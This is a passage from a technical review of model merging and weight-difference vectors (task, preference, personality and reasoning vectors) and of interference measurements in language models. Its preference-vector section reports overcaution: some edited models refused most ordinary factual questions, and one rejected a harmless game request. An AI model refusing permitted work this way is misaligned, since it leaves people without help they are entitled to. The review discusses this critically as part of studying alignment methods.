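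A score between those of the two specialists doesn't rule out separate goals either. No runner can maximise speed and minimise effort at once, so even a planning agent with a distinct module for each goal would have to compromise. Such an agent should differ from a blended gait when circumstances change. On a downhill slope, where speed takes little effort, an agent that weighed both goals would speed up, while a blended gait might stay halfway between the two gaits learned on the flat. Rame and colleagues kept the humanoid's environment the same throughout, so their results are compatible with both possibilities.

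### Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

In 2026, several groups merged language models that had learned different tasks through reinforcement learning, and they reached conflicting conclusions. Most of the tasks have answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that merging harms such models. They downloaded public models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion weights and merged them in pairs. In most pairs, both models had trained on mathematics. The table shows the results of averaging the weights of the larger models.

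| Models | School mathematics (GSM8K): parents | School mathematics: average of weights | Competition mathematics (MATH): parents | Competition mathematics: average of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, pair 1 | 87.3% and 90.8% | 82.4% | 72.5% and 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, pair 2 | 87.3% and 84.2% | 83.0% | 72.5% and 77.6% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, pair 3 | 90.8% and 84.2% | 78.4% | 80.1% and 77.6% | 60.8% |
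| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.8% and 86.2% | 94.2% | 71.5% and 45.5% | 71.9% |

The starting model for the reinforcement learning runs scored 86.0% on school mathematics and 71.5% on competition mathematics. All three merged models scored lower on both tests. This violates the first hypothesis of rewarded soups and doesn't fit local linearity, under which the average of two models should score about the average of their two scores.

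The contrast with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, is weaker than it looks. The merged supervised model beat its parents' average on competition mathematics by 13 points, but only because one parent scored poorly, and it beat the other parent by just 0.4 points. Supervised merging also failed among the smaller models, where task arithmetic left the supervised pair 14.4 points below its parents' average on competition mathematics, compared with 7.8 to 13.4 points below for the three reinforcement learning pairs. Two pairs of these smaller models have the same two reported scores under simple averaging, 55.64% and 47.34%, which may be a copying error.

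Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained two sets of their own specialists on five tasks, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning, and merged each specialist with the others one at a time. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B using task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.7. Each merged score is an average over the specialist's partners.

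| Task | Supervised: specialist → merged | Reinforcement learning: specialist → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 → 52.4 | 64.6 → 62.6 |
| Code | 60.5 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 63.8 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 → 48.2 | 90.0 → 89.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 → 44.9 | 85.2 → 60.7 |
| Ranking documents | 52.8 → 51.1 | 55.7 → 54.6 |
| Average | 65.1 → 50.6 | 72.2 → 66.2 |

The supervised models lost 22% of their average score and the reinforcement learning models lost 8%. (The paper gives the supervised specialists' average as 61.5, but the five scores average 65.1.) The gap also appeared with other base models. With simple averaging, supervised models lost 18% on mathematics, code and instructions at 3 billion weights and 6% at 24 billion. Reinforcement learning models lost 8% at the smaller size and 2% at the larger.

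*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) merged three public agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one specialised in coding, one in using software tools and one in working with long documents. The starting model averaged 48.7 across the three areas, and the specialists averaged 64.4, each in its own area. Task arithmetic reached 58.3, about 60% of the specialists' gain over the starting model. RAM, a method designed for these agents, reached 64.8, and its variant RAM+ reached 66.6, both slightly above the specialists' average.

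There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. The agent trained on long documents scored as well on coding as the coding specialist, at about 41, so the coding tests are weak evidence of whether a merged model has kept a distinct skill. Some of the tool tests were also very small. RAM+ beat the tool specialist by 12.5 points on one of them, but the scores move in steps of about 4 points, which implies a test of 24 questions and a lead of three questions.

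None of these three groups compared merging with training one model on all the tasks together. McClendon (2026) made that comparison in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-8B and AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks across several simulated apps. One specialist trained on the easiest tasks, another on tasks of medium difficulty, and a third model on both. On 168 new tasks, the starting model completed 11, the specialists 21 and 23, two merged models 24 and 26, and the jointly trained model 27.

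McClendon found no statistically detectable difference between merging and joint training, but the test could have missed a sizeable one. The 95% confidence interval for the joint model runs from 10.7% to 21.4%, and each model came from a single training run. The joint model and the better merged model also had only 13 completed tasks in common, so their similar totals don't mean they behaved alike.

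The models did differ on a more sensitive measure, AppWorld's partial credit for the share of automatic checks passed. The joint model averaged 0.54, the medium-difficulty specialist 0.52, and the merged models 0.45 and 0.46. McClendon treats this result cautiously because it conflicts with the ranking by completed tasks. But the share of checks passed was also the training reward, so it is the more relevant measure of how well merging preserves what the models learned to pursue, and the merged models clearly did worse on it.

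### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Models | What the specialists learned | Weights changed by reinforcement learning | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Public, from different developers | Mostly mathematics in both | 14% to 53% | Average of the two parents |
| Ren and colleagues | Trained for the study with one recipe | Five different tasks | Changes 8 to 11 times shorter than in supervised fine-tuning | Each specialist on its own task |
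| Yuan, Shi and colleagues | Public, from different developers | Coding, tools, long documents | 3%, 46% and 54% | Each specialist in its own area |
| McClendon | Trained for the study with one recipe | Easier and harder tasks of one kind | Low-rank changes, spread over the same layers | Joint training |

The training recipe probably explains part of the disagreement. Merging did well in the two studies that trained their own specialists with a single recipe. McClendon's runs were also short, with about ten rounds of reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues merged models from developers who had used different data and, in some cases, different algorithms. Two such models can both be good at mathematics and still depend on incompatible changes. But mixed origins alone aren't enough to make merging fail. The agents that Yuan, Shi and colleagues merged also came from different developers, and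 simple task arithmetic kept more than half of their gains.

The starting point gave reinforcement learning an advantage in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. They fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction data before applying reinforcement learning, so merging could undo only what reinforcement learning had added, not the skills learned earlier. The supervised specialists started from the base model without this preparation. The two sets of specialists also learned to follow instructions from different training signals, which may be why their scores were so far apart even before merging. A fairer comparison would start both sets from the same model and measure how much of each specialist's gain survives merging.

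Scoring may have made some of the failures look worse than they were. Wu and colleagues also merged a mathematics model with a coding model. The coding model alone solved 57% of the competition problems but only 5% of the much easier school problems. A lack of mathematical skill can't explain this gap, so the scoring program probably failed to find the answers in the model's output. A merged model could lose points in the same way if it mixed two styles of presenting an answer.

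Answer format is less likely to explain the loss of coding ability in that pair. Both parents solved at least 33% of the problems on one coding test, but the model made by averaging them solved only 15%, so the merge damaged a skill they shared.

Wu and colleagues recovered much of this loss by resolving conflicts one weight at a time. Where the two models had changed a weight in opposite directions, their method kept the change from the model that was more sensitive to that weight. It also dropped some of the smaller changes at random. The coding score rose to 31%, although the models conflicted on only 2% of their weights. For one of the 7B pairs, removing the conflict rule lowered the competition mathematics score from 70.8% to 63.5%. This suggests that a small share of the weights caused much of the interference. However, the models combined with this method usually still performed worse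 than the better of the two original models.

The angle between the weight changes can't by itself explain the disagreement, because nearly orthogonal changes have been used to explain both failure and success. Wu and colleagues found that changes from different runs were nearly orthogonal and concluded that this makes merging fragile. Ren and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning produces changes that are closer to orthogonal and that these are easier to merge. McClendon measured cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 and used them to explain why complicated merging methods did no better than simple ones.

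McClendon's measurements do show that the angles carry some information about training. Random low-rank changes of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from a single run had cosines of about 0.8. The cosine between the two specialists rose from 0.002 to 0.10 during training, so they were evidently learning something in common, even though their changes remained almost perpendicular.

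Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the models' internal activity. They reduced the activity in one layer to two dimensions and estimated how often it fell in each region. The merged reinforcement learning model's activity fell outside the well-populated regions, while the merged supervised model's stayed inside one. But the activity of one reinforcement learning parent also fell slightly outside, yet that parent worked well. The comparison also involved only one pair of each kind, so it is weak evidence about what goes wrong in general.

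### Sparse changes and short changes

Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged. In the models that Wu and colleagues examined, it left between 47% and 86% of the weights the same. Supervised fine-tuning usually changed more, but one supervised model left 60% of its weights unchanged, which is within the range for reinforcement learning.

Rounding accounts for some of this sparsity. The released models store each weight in a 16-bit format with few significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so a change of less than half a step disappears when the developers save the model. Training that changes every weight very slightly will therefore appear to leave many of them unchanged.

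Sparsity affects merging because averaging weakens changes that occur in only one agent. If training raises a weight by 0.03 in one of three agents and leaves it unchanged in the other two, the average rises by only 0.01. RAM avoids this by keeping such changes at full strength and averaging only the weights that changed in several agents. RAM+ also enlarges the changes unique to one agent by up to 20%.

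Yuan, Shi and colleagues took the weights that only one of the three agents had changed and applied just those changes to the starting model. Performance improved in that agent's area and hardly fell in the others. Reducing the changes to a third of their size removed much of the benefit. For the coding agent, these unique changes affected only about 0.2% of the model's weights.

Of these results, this one comes closest to evidence for separate components. But "unique" only means that training two particular agents didn't change those weights, and merging with different agents would pick out a different set. The experiment would be stronger if it also applied an equally large set of changes to weights that the agents shared. If those changes improved performance in the agent's own area just as much and did as little harm elsewhere, the unique weights would have no special role. The experiment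 also transferred skill at a kind of task, and didn't test whether the model would pursue the same end in a new setting.

Reinforcement learning also produces much shorter task vectors than supervised training. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (*Decouple before Integration*, 2026) compared supervised and reinforcement learning versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same dataset, and the supervised task vector was about 30 times as long. Ren and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their supervised and reinforcement learning vectors had lengths of 6.50 and 0.78 for mathematics, 7.75 and 0.71 for code, and 4.83 and 0.64 for following instructions.

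Part of the gap that Ren and colleagues found comes from the training data. When they used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself, the mathematics vector shrank from 6.50 to 2.36. A model needs to change less to repeat its own correct answers than to imitate someone else's. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times as high as reinforcement learning did.

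Ren and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning slows down as it succeeds. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. Once every answer to a prompt earns full reward, none differs from the average, and the updates stop. Supervised fine-tuning updates also shrink as the model comes to predict the training answers, so Ren and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that these updates stay equally strong.

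Short weight changes would make models easier to merge even if the models had no separate parts. In a smooth network, making both changes ten times shorter reduces their interference about a hundredfold. Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and direction by moving each specialist towards the merged model and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. The random move did little harm to either kind of specialist, while the move towards the merged model hurt the supervised specialist but not the one trained by reinforcement learning. The random moves show that direction matters within each kind of training, but not that reinforcement learning finds more compatible directions, because its specialists were much closer to the merged model to begin with.

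A vector's length is also a poor guide to how much it affects behaviour. In the comparison by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, the starting model averaged 19.0 on six mathematics tests. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 44.1, and reinforcement learning raised it to 45.5 with a vector about one-thirtieth as long. Adding the two vectors at full strength gave about 46.9, better than either model alone. Tuning the coefficients and removing small weight changes brought the score to 49.3.

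This success is less surprising than the researchers' description of the two vectors as severely conflicting suggests. They base that description on 45% of the weights having changed in opposite directions. But two unrelated vectors would have opposite signs in about half of their entries, so 45% is not evidence of unusual conflict. Removing the small changes, which was meant to reduce the conflict, added only 0.2 points once the coefficients had been tuned.

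To find out whether reinforcement learning itself makes models easier to merge, researchers would need to compare specialists that start from the same model and improve by the same amount. They could then lengthen the reinforcement learning runs, or shorten the supervised ones, until the task vectors had similar lengths. Any remaining advantage for reinforcement learning would have to come from the vectors' directions. Local linearity predicts that the advantage would disappear.

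## Preferences, personality traits and reasoning as weight differences

Researchers can also subtract one fine-tuned model from another. If two models start from the same weights and train on the same text, but are trained to favour different answers, the subtraction should cancel what both learned from the text and leave the effect of favouring different answers. The result is a better candidate for an objective than an ordinary task vector, which mixes the two effects. Three studies from 2025 extracted preferences, personality traits and reasoning ability as weight differences. The preference and reasoning studies compared two fine-tuned models in this way, while the personality study used ordinary task vectors.

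### Preference vectors

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to make a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness separately adjustable. Their dataset contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, with labels for which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. They trained models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For each quality, one model learned from the original labels and another from swapped labels, so the second learned to prefer the worse answer. The preference vector is the difference between them:

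φ_helpful = θ_helpful+ − θ_helpful−

The harmlessness vector has the same form, and the edited model is

θ_new = θ_base + η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless

The researchers built vectors for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and set both scaling coefficients η to 1 in the main tests. They compared these vectors with a rewarded soup and with three methods that train a single model to be both helpful and safe. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness within a limit on harm. BFPO ranks answers by both qualities at once, and safety-first DPO considers helpfulness only when both answers are safe.

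The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from models trained on the same preference dataset. The refusal score, from 0 to 1, is GPT-4o's rating of how far the model refused to answer ordinary factual questions.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
| Rewarded soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 0.19 |
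| Safe-RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 0.21 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 0.07 |
| Safety-first DPO | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.07 |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful answers, but the rewarded soup and Safe-RLHF did better on harmlessness. Human raters agreed, preferring the preference-vector model in 78% of helpfulness comparisons, against 52% for the next best method. On harmlessness, they preferred it in 52% of comparisons, against 59% for the rewarded soup.

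The training algorithm explains some of these differences, because the soup and Safe-RLHF used reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to build preference vectors, helpfulness rose to 2.47 and harmlessness to 5.93, both higher than the soup's scores, but the refusal score rose sharply to 0.70. A model can therefore score very well on harmlessness while declining most ordinary questions, which looks more like a general tendency to refuse than a goal of preventing harm.

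The swapped labels can also be used to test local linearity. At the start of DPO training, swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient. If the log-probabilities of the answers were linear in the weights, the two runs would remain mirror images, and their task vectors would have a cosine of −1. The measured cosines were between −0.47 and −0.71. Random variation between runs probably does not explain the difference, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, where repeated runs with different seeds had cosines of about 0.998. If the two vectors are equally long, the part they share is 14% to 27% of each one's squared length.

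Subtracting the swapped-label model removes this shared part, and it raised harmlessness on Llama-3.1-8B to 3.25, compared with 1.27 when using only the models trained on the original labels. But the subtraction also makes each vector about 1.8 times as long, so some of the improvement may come from taking a larger step. Lengthening the original-label vectors by the same factor would show how much.

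In these tests, changing the coefficients caused only mild trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. The two vectors have cosines of 0.34 to 0.40, far above the level for unrelated vectors, and Liang and colleagues attribute the mild trade-offs to this partial similarity. The trade-offs were clearer when they added more preferences to Llama-3.2-3B. A vector for supportive counselling lowered harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91 and honesty from −1.17 to −1.86, which is below the unedited model's −1.58. When they added the helpfulness, harmlessness, counselling and honesty vectors together, every score was still better than the unedited model's.

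Individual answers can be harder to predict than the average scores. One prompt asked for realistic escape methods in a game about robbing a convenience store. With only the harmlessness vector, the model still suggested a game with hidden pathways to the exit. Adding the helpfulness vector made it reject any game with "any form of cruel behaviour, simulated or otherwise". Although this is only one example, it shows that a helpfulness vector can make a particular answer less helpful.

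The researchers checked general ability with a multiple-choice test of common sense, and scores held up at moderate coefficients. The main evaluation also used prompts from several datasets outside the training data, so the effects aren't limited to prompts from the training data. However, all the tests scored written answers, and none checked whether a model would act to prevent harm.

### Personality vectors

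In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) studied the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues showing a high level of the trait and another on dialogues showing a low level. They then subtracted the original model's weights from those of each copy, which gave ten personality vectors. To measure personality, they asked each model the 44 items of a standard questionnaire as interview questions, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings.

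For a single trait, the correlation between the score and the scaling coefficient was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. The effect continued to grow beyond a coefficient of 1. The model with low agreeableness generated text describing itself as "only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal" at a coefficient of 1, and text calling the reader "just a pawn in my game" at 2. Performance on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, stayed stable over this range.

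Combining all five traits worked less well. AlpacaEval scores fell when the five coefficients added up to more than 2, so the researchers limited each to 0.4. With that limit, the average correlation between the intended and measured traits was 0.58. It rose to 0.65 when they randomly removed half of each vector's entries and doubled the rest, a method called DaRE. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83. Some of the drop from 0.9 may come from the narrower range of coefficients, because small changes are harder to detect among random variation.

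Subtraction did not reliably reverse a trait. The table shows questionnaire scores after Sun and colleagues applied each vector with a coefficient of −1.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

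Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise that trait's score. According to the paper's text, it did, but all five scores fall in the paper's table. The edited models also began to say that they were AIs and had no feelings, which suggests that every fine-tuning run had taught the model to talk like a person and that subtracting any of the vectors weakens that habit. The vectors have cosines above 0.3 with one another, even those for opposite traits.

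The vectors still carry information about specific traits, because subtracting the low-trait vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait one. For extraversion, subtracting the low vector lowered the score by 0.05, and subtracting the high vector lowered it by 1.45. If the effects add, each subtraction combines a shared drop of 0.75 with a trait-specific shift of 0.70, up for the low vector and down for the high one. Taking the difference between the high and low vectors, as in preference vectors, would cancel the shared part.

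Personality vectors also changed models fine-tuned for other purposes. The researchers combined them with vectors from role-playing models, using coefficients of 1.4 for personality and 0.6 for the character. The high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score of a model playing Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. The weaker Beethoven character is unlikely to explain this increase, since the original model scored only 2.8. The same vector, trained on English dialogues, raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one. The low-extraversion vector barely changed either model. In models that also process images, personality vectors changed how the models described their feelings about photographs.

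These results show that the effect isn't tied to English wording or to the training dialogues, but they mostly concern how a model describes itself. With the low-conscientiousness vector applied, for instance, a model playing Voldemort said "I do not make plans, I act", but that doesn't show it would plan less when given a task.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a wide gap between how language models describe themselves and how they behave. Prompting twelve models to adopt an agreeable personality strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness. But it had little or no consistent effect on how often they switched to the user's view when they saw a moral dilemma they had already answered again, this time with a user's conflicting opinion. A prompt for greater self-control likewise had no clear effect on risk-taking in a card game.

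Han and colleagues changed prompts rather than weights, so personality vectors could affect behaviour more deeply than prompts do. But Sun and colleagues found that, on questionnaire items, the hidden states of their fine-tuned models closely matched those of the original model with a personality prompt. Sun and colleagues suggest that the vectors bring out traits the original model could already express. Running the moral-dilemma task on models with high- and low-agreeableness vectors would show whether the weight change affects more than self-description.

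### Reasoning vectors

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a model's ability to solve problems in several steps. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 that had trained on the same school mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. The reasoning vector is

v_reason = θ_RL − θ_SFT

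They added it at full strength to the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5. In some tests they also put "Think step by step" before each problem.

| Benchmark | 1.5B: original | 1.5B: vector | 1.5B: vector and prompt | 7B: original | 7B: vector | 7B: vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
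| BigBenchHard (logic and other puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

The paper emphasises improvements from using the vector and the prompt together. Without a test of the original model with the same prompt, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the vector. The vector alone raised GSM8K by 2.6 points in the smaller model and 3.6 in the larger. Each result comes from a single run, and some gains amount to only a few questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is about four problems.

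Some of the gains may also come from changes in how the model formats its answers. Zbeeb and colleagues noticed that outputs were more consistently formatted after they added the vector. The smaller model's BigBenchHard score rose by ten points and the larger model's by less than one, which could happen if the scoring program had been missing some of the smaller model's correct answers. On SciQ, which has four options per question, the smaller model scores close to chance with or without the vector.

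The GSM8K gains carried over to problems altered with larger numbers, irrelevant digits or shuffled sentences, where the vector alone improved the smaller model by 2.6 to 3.7 points. A vector from reinforcement learning on code also raised GSM8K by 2.1 points. These results make it less likely that the vector only stores solutions to particular mathematics problems, though a general habit of writing out steps carefully could produce the same pattern.

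Subtracting the vector lowered GSM8K accuracy from 45.1% to 33.4%. This drop is more than four times the gain from adding the vector alone, although the paper describes addition and subtraction as symmetric. The subtracted model had the "Think step by step" prompt, while the original model did not. A random-vector control, like the one in the CLIP and GPT-2 experiments, would show how much of the drop came from general damage.

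It is also unclear what the subtraction of the supervised model removes. In one place, the paper describes the reinforcement learning model as having trained further from the supervised one, in which case the vector is simply the change from reinforcement learning. Elsewhere, it describes two separate runs from the same starting point, and *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) interprets it this way. The reasoning vector would then be

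v_reason = τ_RL − τ_SFT

Adding the vector would also subtract a task vector for imitating written solutions. If that imitation had made the model worse at reasoning, reversing it could explain part of the gain. *Knowledge is Not Enough* also objects that there is no formal argument for why the vector should transfer to another model.

Transfer can depend heavily on the receiving model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors, which change a network's activations instead of its weights, and trained them by reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. A vector trained for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised the instruction-following version's score from 39.9 to 57.6, close to the 61.1 from that version's own vector. In the other direction, the instruction-following version's vector raised the base model's score from 1.2 to only 20.8, compared with 56.8 for the base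 model's own vector. This suggests that a steering vector isn't a self-contained skill that works in any model.

### Telling an objective from a skill or style

Weight differences for helpfulness or extraversion can be scaled, combined and transferred, but this can't show that they contain objectives. The same operations work for writing styles, and a style such as a formal tone is not a goal. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, subtracted the weights of models trained on contrasting styles and added the difference to a base model. They could then adjust a style's strength, transfer it to other tasks and combine it with other styles.

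A better test would use situations where the same objective calls for a different style of answer. Suppose someone asks what to do after a child swallows bleach. A model aimed at preventing harm should give clear instructions, while a model that has only learned to be cautious might refuse. To pass, the harmlessness vector would have to produce more refusals on dangerous requests and fewer on emergencies like this one.

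Adding a skill to a model should also have a different effect from adding an objective. Researchers could add a reasoning vector to two models, one trained to prefer harmless answers and the other to prefer harmful ones. Each model should get better at pursuing its own preference if the vector carries a skill, whereas a vector that carries an objective should shift what both models pursue. The existing experiments can't distinguish these outcomes because their reasoning tests score only whether answers are correct, and either better reasoning or a stronger tendency to aim for correct answers would raise the score.

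The competing goals are easier to identify in the maze agent from Langosco's team, which sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese in the maze from its activations with cheese. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose paths reached higher into the corner. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese, and adding the top-right vector made it more likely to head for the corner. Doing both produced both effects, which Turner, who devised the top-right vector, called a "limited but substantial" way to mix goals. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector had little effect. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that the top-right vector changes what the agent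 perceives, not what it values. Adding the vector could create the illusion of a path to the corner, while subtracting it would do nothing if no such path was there. Mini and colleagues also found that subtracting the cheese vector often works like hiding the cheese. Both edits change activations rather than weights, so the result doesn't show that weight changes for two goals would combine the same way.

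## Measurements of interference between task vectors

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) measures interference directly by comparing the predictions of merged language models with those the models would make if the effects of the two task vectors simply added up. Unlike the disentanglement error for image models, this comparison works even when both vectors affect the same prompts, so it could also apply to competing objectives.

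### The interaction ratio

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, with three random seeds for each task. They rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, because a pair of short vectors could look more additive just by staying close to the base model. For each pair, they built models with the weights

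θ(α, β) = θ_pre + ατ_A + βτ_B

where α and β each run from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This gives a 7×7 grid. Along two of its edges one coefficient is zero, so the model has only one of the two vectors. The other 36 models with both coefficients above zero combine the two.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The additive prediction for a merged model is

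logits with A alone + logits with B alone − logits of the base model

The subtraction avoids counting the base model twice. Kumar and colleagues used the same formula to run several specialists side by side. Here it serves only as a comparison for models with merged weights.

Suppose a base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. Adding vector A alone raises "yes" to 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, and adding vector B alone does the same. Each vector raises the logit for "yes" by 0.69 relative to "no". Without interference, adding both would raise it by 1.39, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the merged model gives "yes" 90%, the extra ten points are interference.

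Zhu and colleagues summarise such gaps using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ:

interaction ratio = average JSD(merged, predicted) / average JSD(merged, base)

Both averages cover all the prompts and the 36 combined models. In the yes-or-no example, the two divergences are 0.010 and 0.102, so the ratio is about 10%.

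The prediction uses the actual outputs of each single-vector model, so it already includes any curvature in the effect of each vector alone. The ratio can therefore be zero even if the network doesn't respond linearly to its weights, which makes this test more lenient than the post-hoc linearization that CLIP failed.

### Interference depends on the prompt

The main comparison is between code+math and code+safety. Within each seed, both pairs contain the same code vector, so any difference between them comes from the math and safety vectors. The table shows the interaction ratios on four kinds of prompt.

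| Prompts | Code + math | Code + safety | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |

The differences on code and instruction prompts are statistically clear, but the other two differences are compatible with zero. So the same merged weights can combine well on one kind of prompt and poorly on another.

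A smooth network can behave this way without separate parts. For small changes, the gap between the merged output and the additive prediction is approximately

τ_Aᵀ H(x) τ_B

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output on input x. In the toy network whose output is the product of its two weights, this formula gives the interference of 0.13 found earlier. In a real network H(x) varies with the prompt, so interference can vary too.

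The result on mathematics prompts should be interpreted carefully, because the ratio measures interference relative to how far the merged model's outputs moved from the base model's. In absolute terms, code+safety interfered 2.4 times as much as code+math on these prompts, but it also moved the outputs 2.3 times as far. The main measure also covers only the first token of a response. When Zhu and colleagues scored whole reference solutions to public mathematics problems, code+safety interfered more than code+math by 1.9 points, a small but detectable difference.

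### The same prompts in different templates

Chatbots usually receive a prompt inside a template, which is fixed text that marks where the instruction ends and the response should begin. Zhu and colleagues presented 60 public coding problems in three ways. As plain text, the problems produced 6.9 points more interference for code+safety than for code+math. The difference was 0.3 points in the Alpaca template, which the adapters had seen in training, and 12.5 points in ChatML, the base model's own chat template, which they had not. The researchers had predicted that ChatML would hide the difference too.

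They conclude that tests in the training template can miss interference that appears elsewhere. A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), traced the drop to the ratio's denominator, the vectors' total effect. The Alpaca template made the merged model's outputs differ from the base model's about 13 times as much, while the absolute amount of interference stayed the same or grew. The merge is close to additive for a developer who always uses the training template, but this is weak evidence of how it will behave with other prompts.

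The low ratio in the training template also depends on merging only two vectors. Zhu found that the ratio rose from 0.3% with two vectors to 20% with four and 82% with six.

Running the code the merged models wrote didn't settle whether the interference matters in practice. On one benchmark, code+safety showed 4.1 percentage points more interference in the share of problems solved (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6). On another, the difference was −0.1 points (−2.7 to 2.4). The first interval is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect, although Zhu and colleagues describe such benchmarks as insensitive to the interference.

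### Predictions for new pairs and other models

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which pairs would interfere. Before training adapters for summarization and translation, they predicted that each would interfere a lot when paired with safety or instructions, less with code, and least with mathematics. This gave eight comparisons between a pair expected to rank high and a pair expected to rank low. All eight came out as predicted when the researchers averaged over six kinds of prompt.

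All eight predicted comparisons held, but they are weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because the pairs share adapters. Only 12 distinct ways of assigning the predictions were possible, so the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest this design could produce. Some margins were also narrow. Safety+summarization, predicted to rank high, had a ratio of 9.4%, while math+summarization, predicted to rank low, had a ratio of 8.5%. When measured separately by prompt type, all eight comparisons held on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, but only four held on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

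The highest ratio for any new pair on any single kind of prompt was 38.7%, for safety+translation on summarization prompts. Neither vector came from training on summarization, so weight disentanglement would require the merged model to behave like the base model on these prompts. Interference can therefore be strongest on prompts where disentanglement would leave the base model's behavior unchanged.

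The difference between code+safety and code+math also appeared in other models. The researchers chose this comparison after exploring the 1.5B model's results, but they committed to it before testing the others.

| Model | Difference on code prompts | Difference on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights trained | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 7.6 |
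| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The second row shows that low-rank adapters don't cause the difference, though it is smaller without them. The difference is largest in the 7B model, which is surprising if larger models respond more linearly to fine-tuning, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggested for CLIP. But a difference between two pairs doesn't show how much task vectors interfere in large models overall.

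All these results come from three training seeds and 60 prompts of each kind. Measuring only the first token probably overstates interference over a whole response. When Zhu followed merged models for 48 tokens, absolute interference was highest at the first token and then fell by a factor of 5 to 35.

### Random vectors and repeated runs

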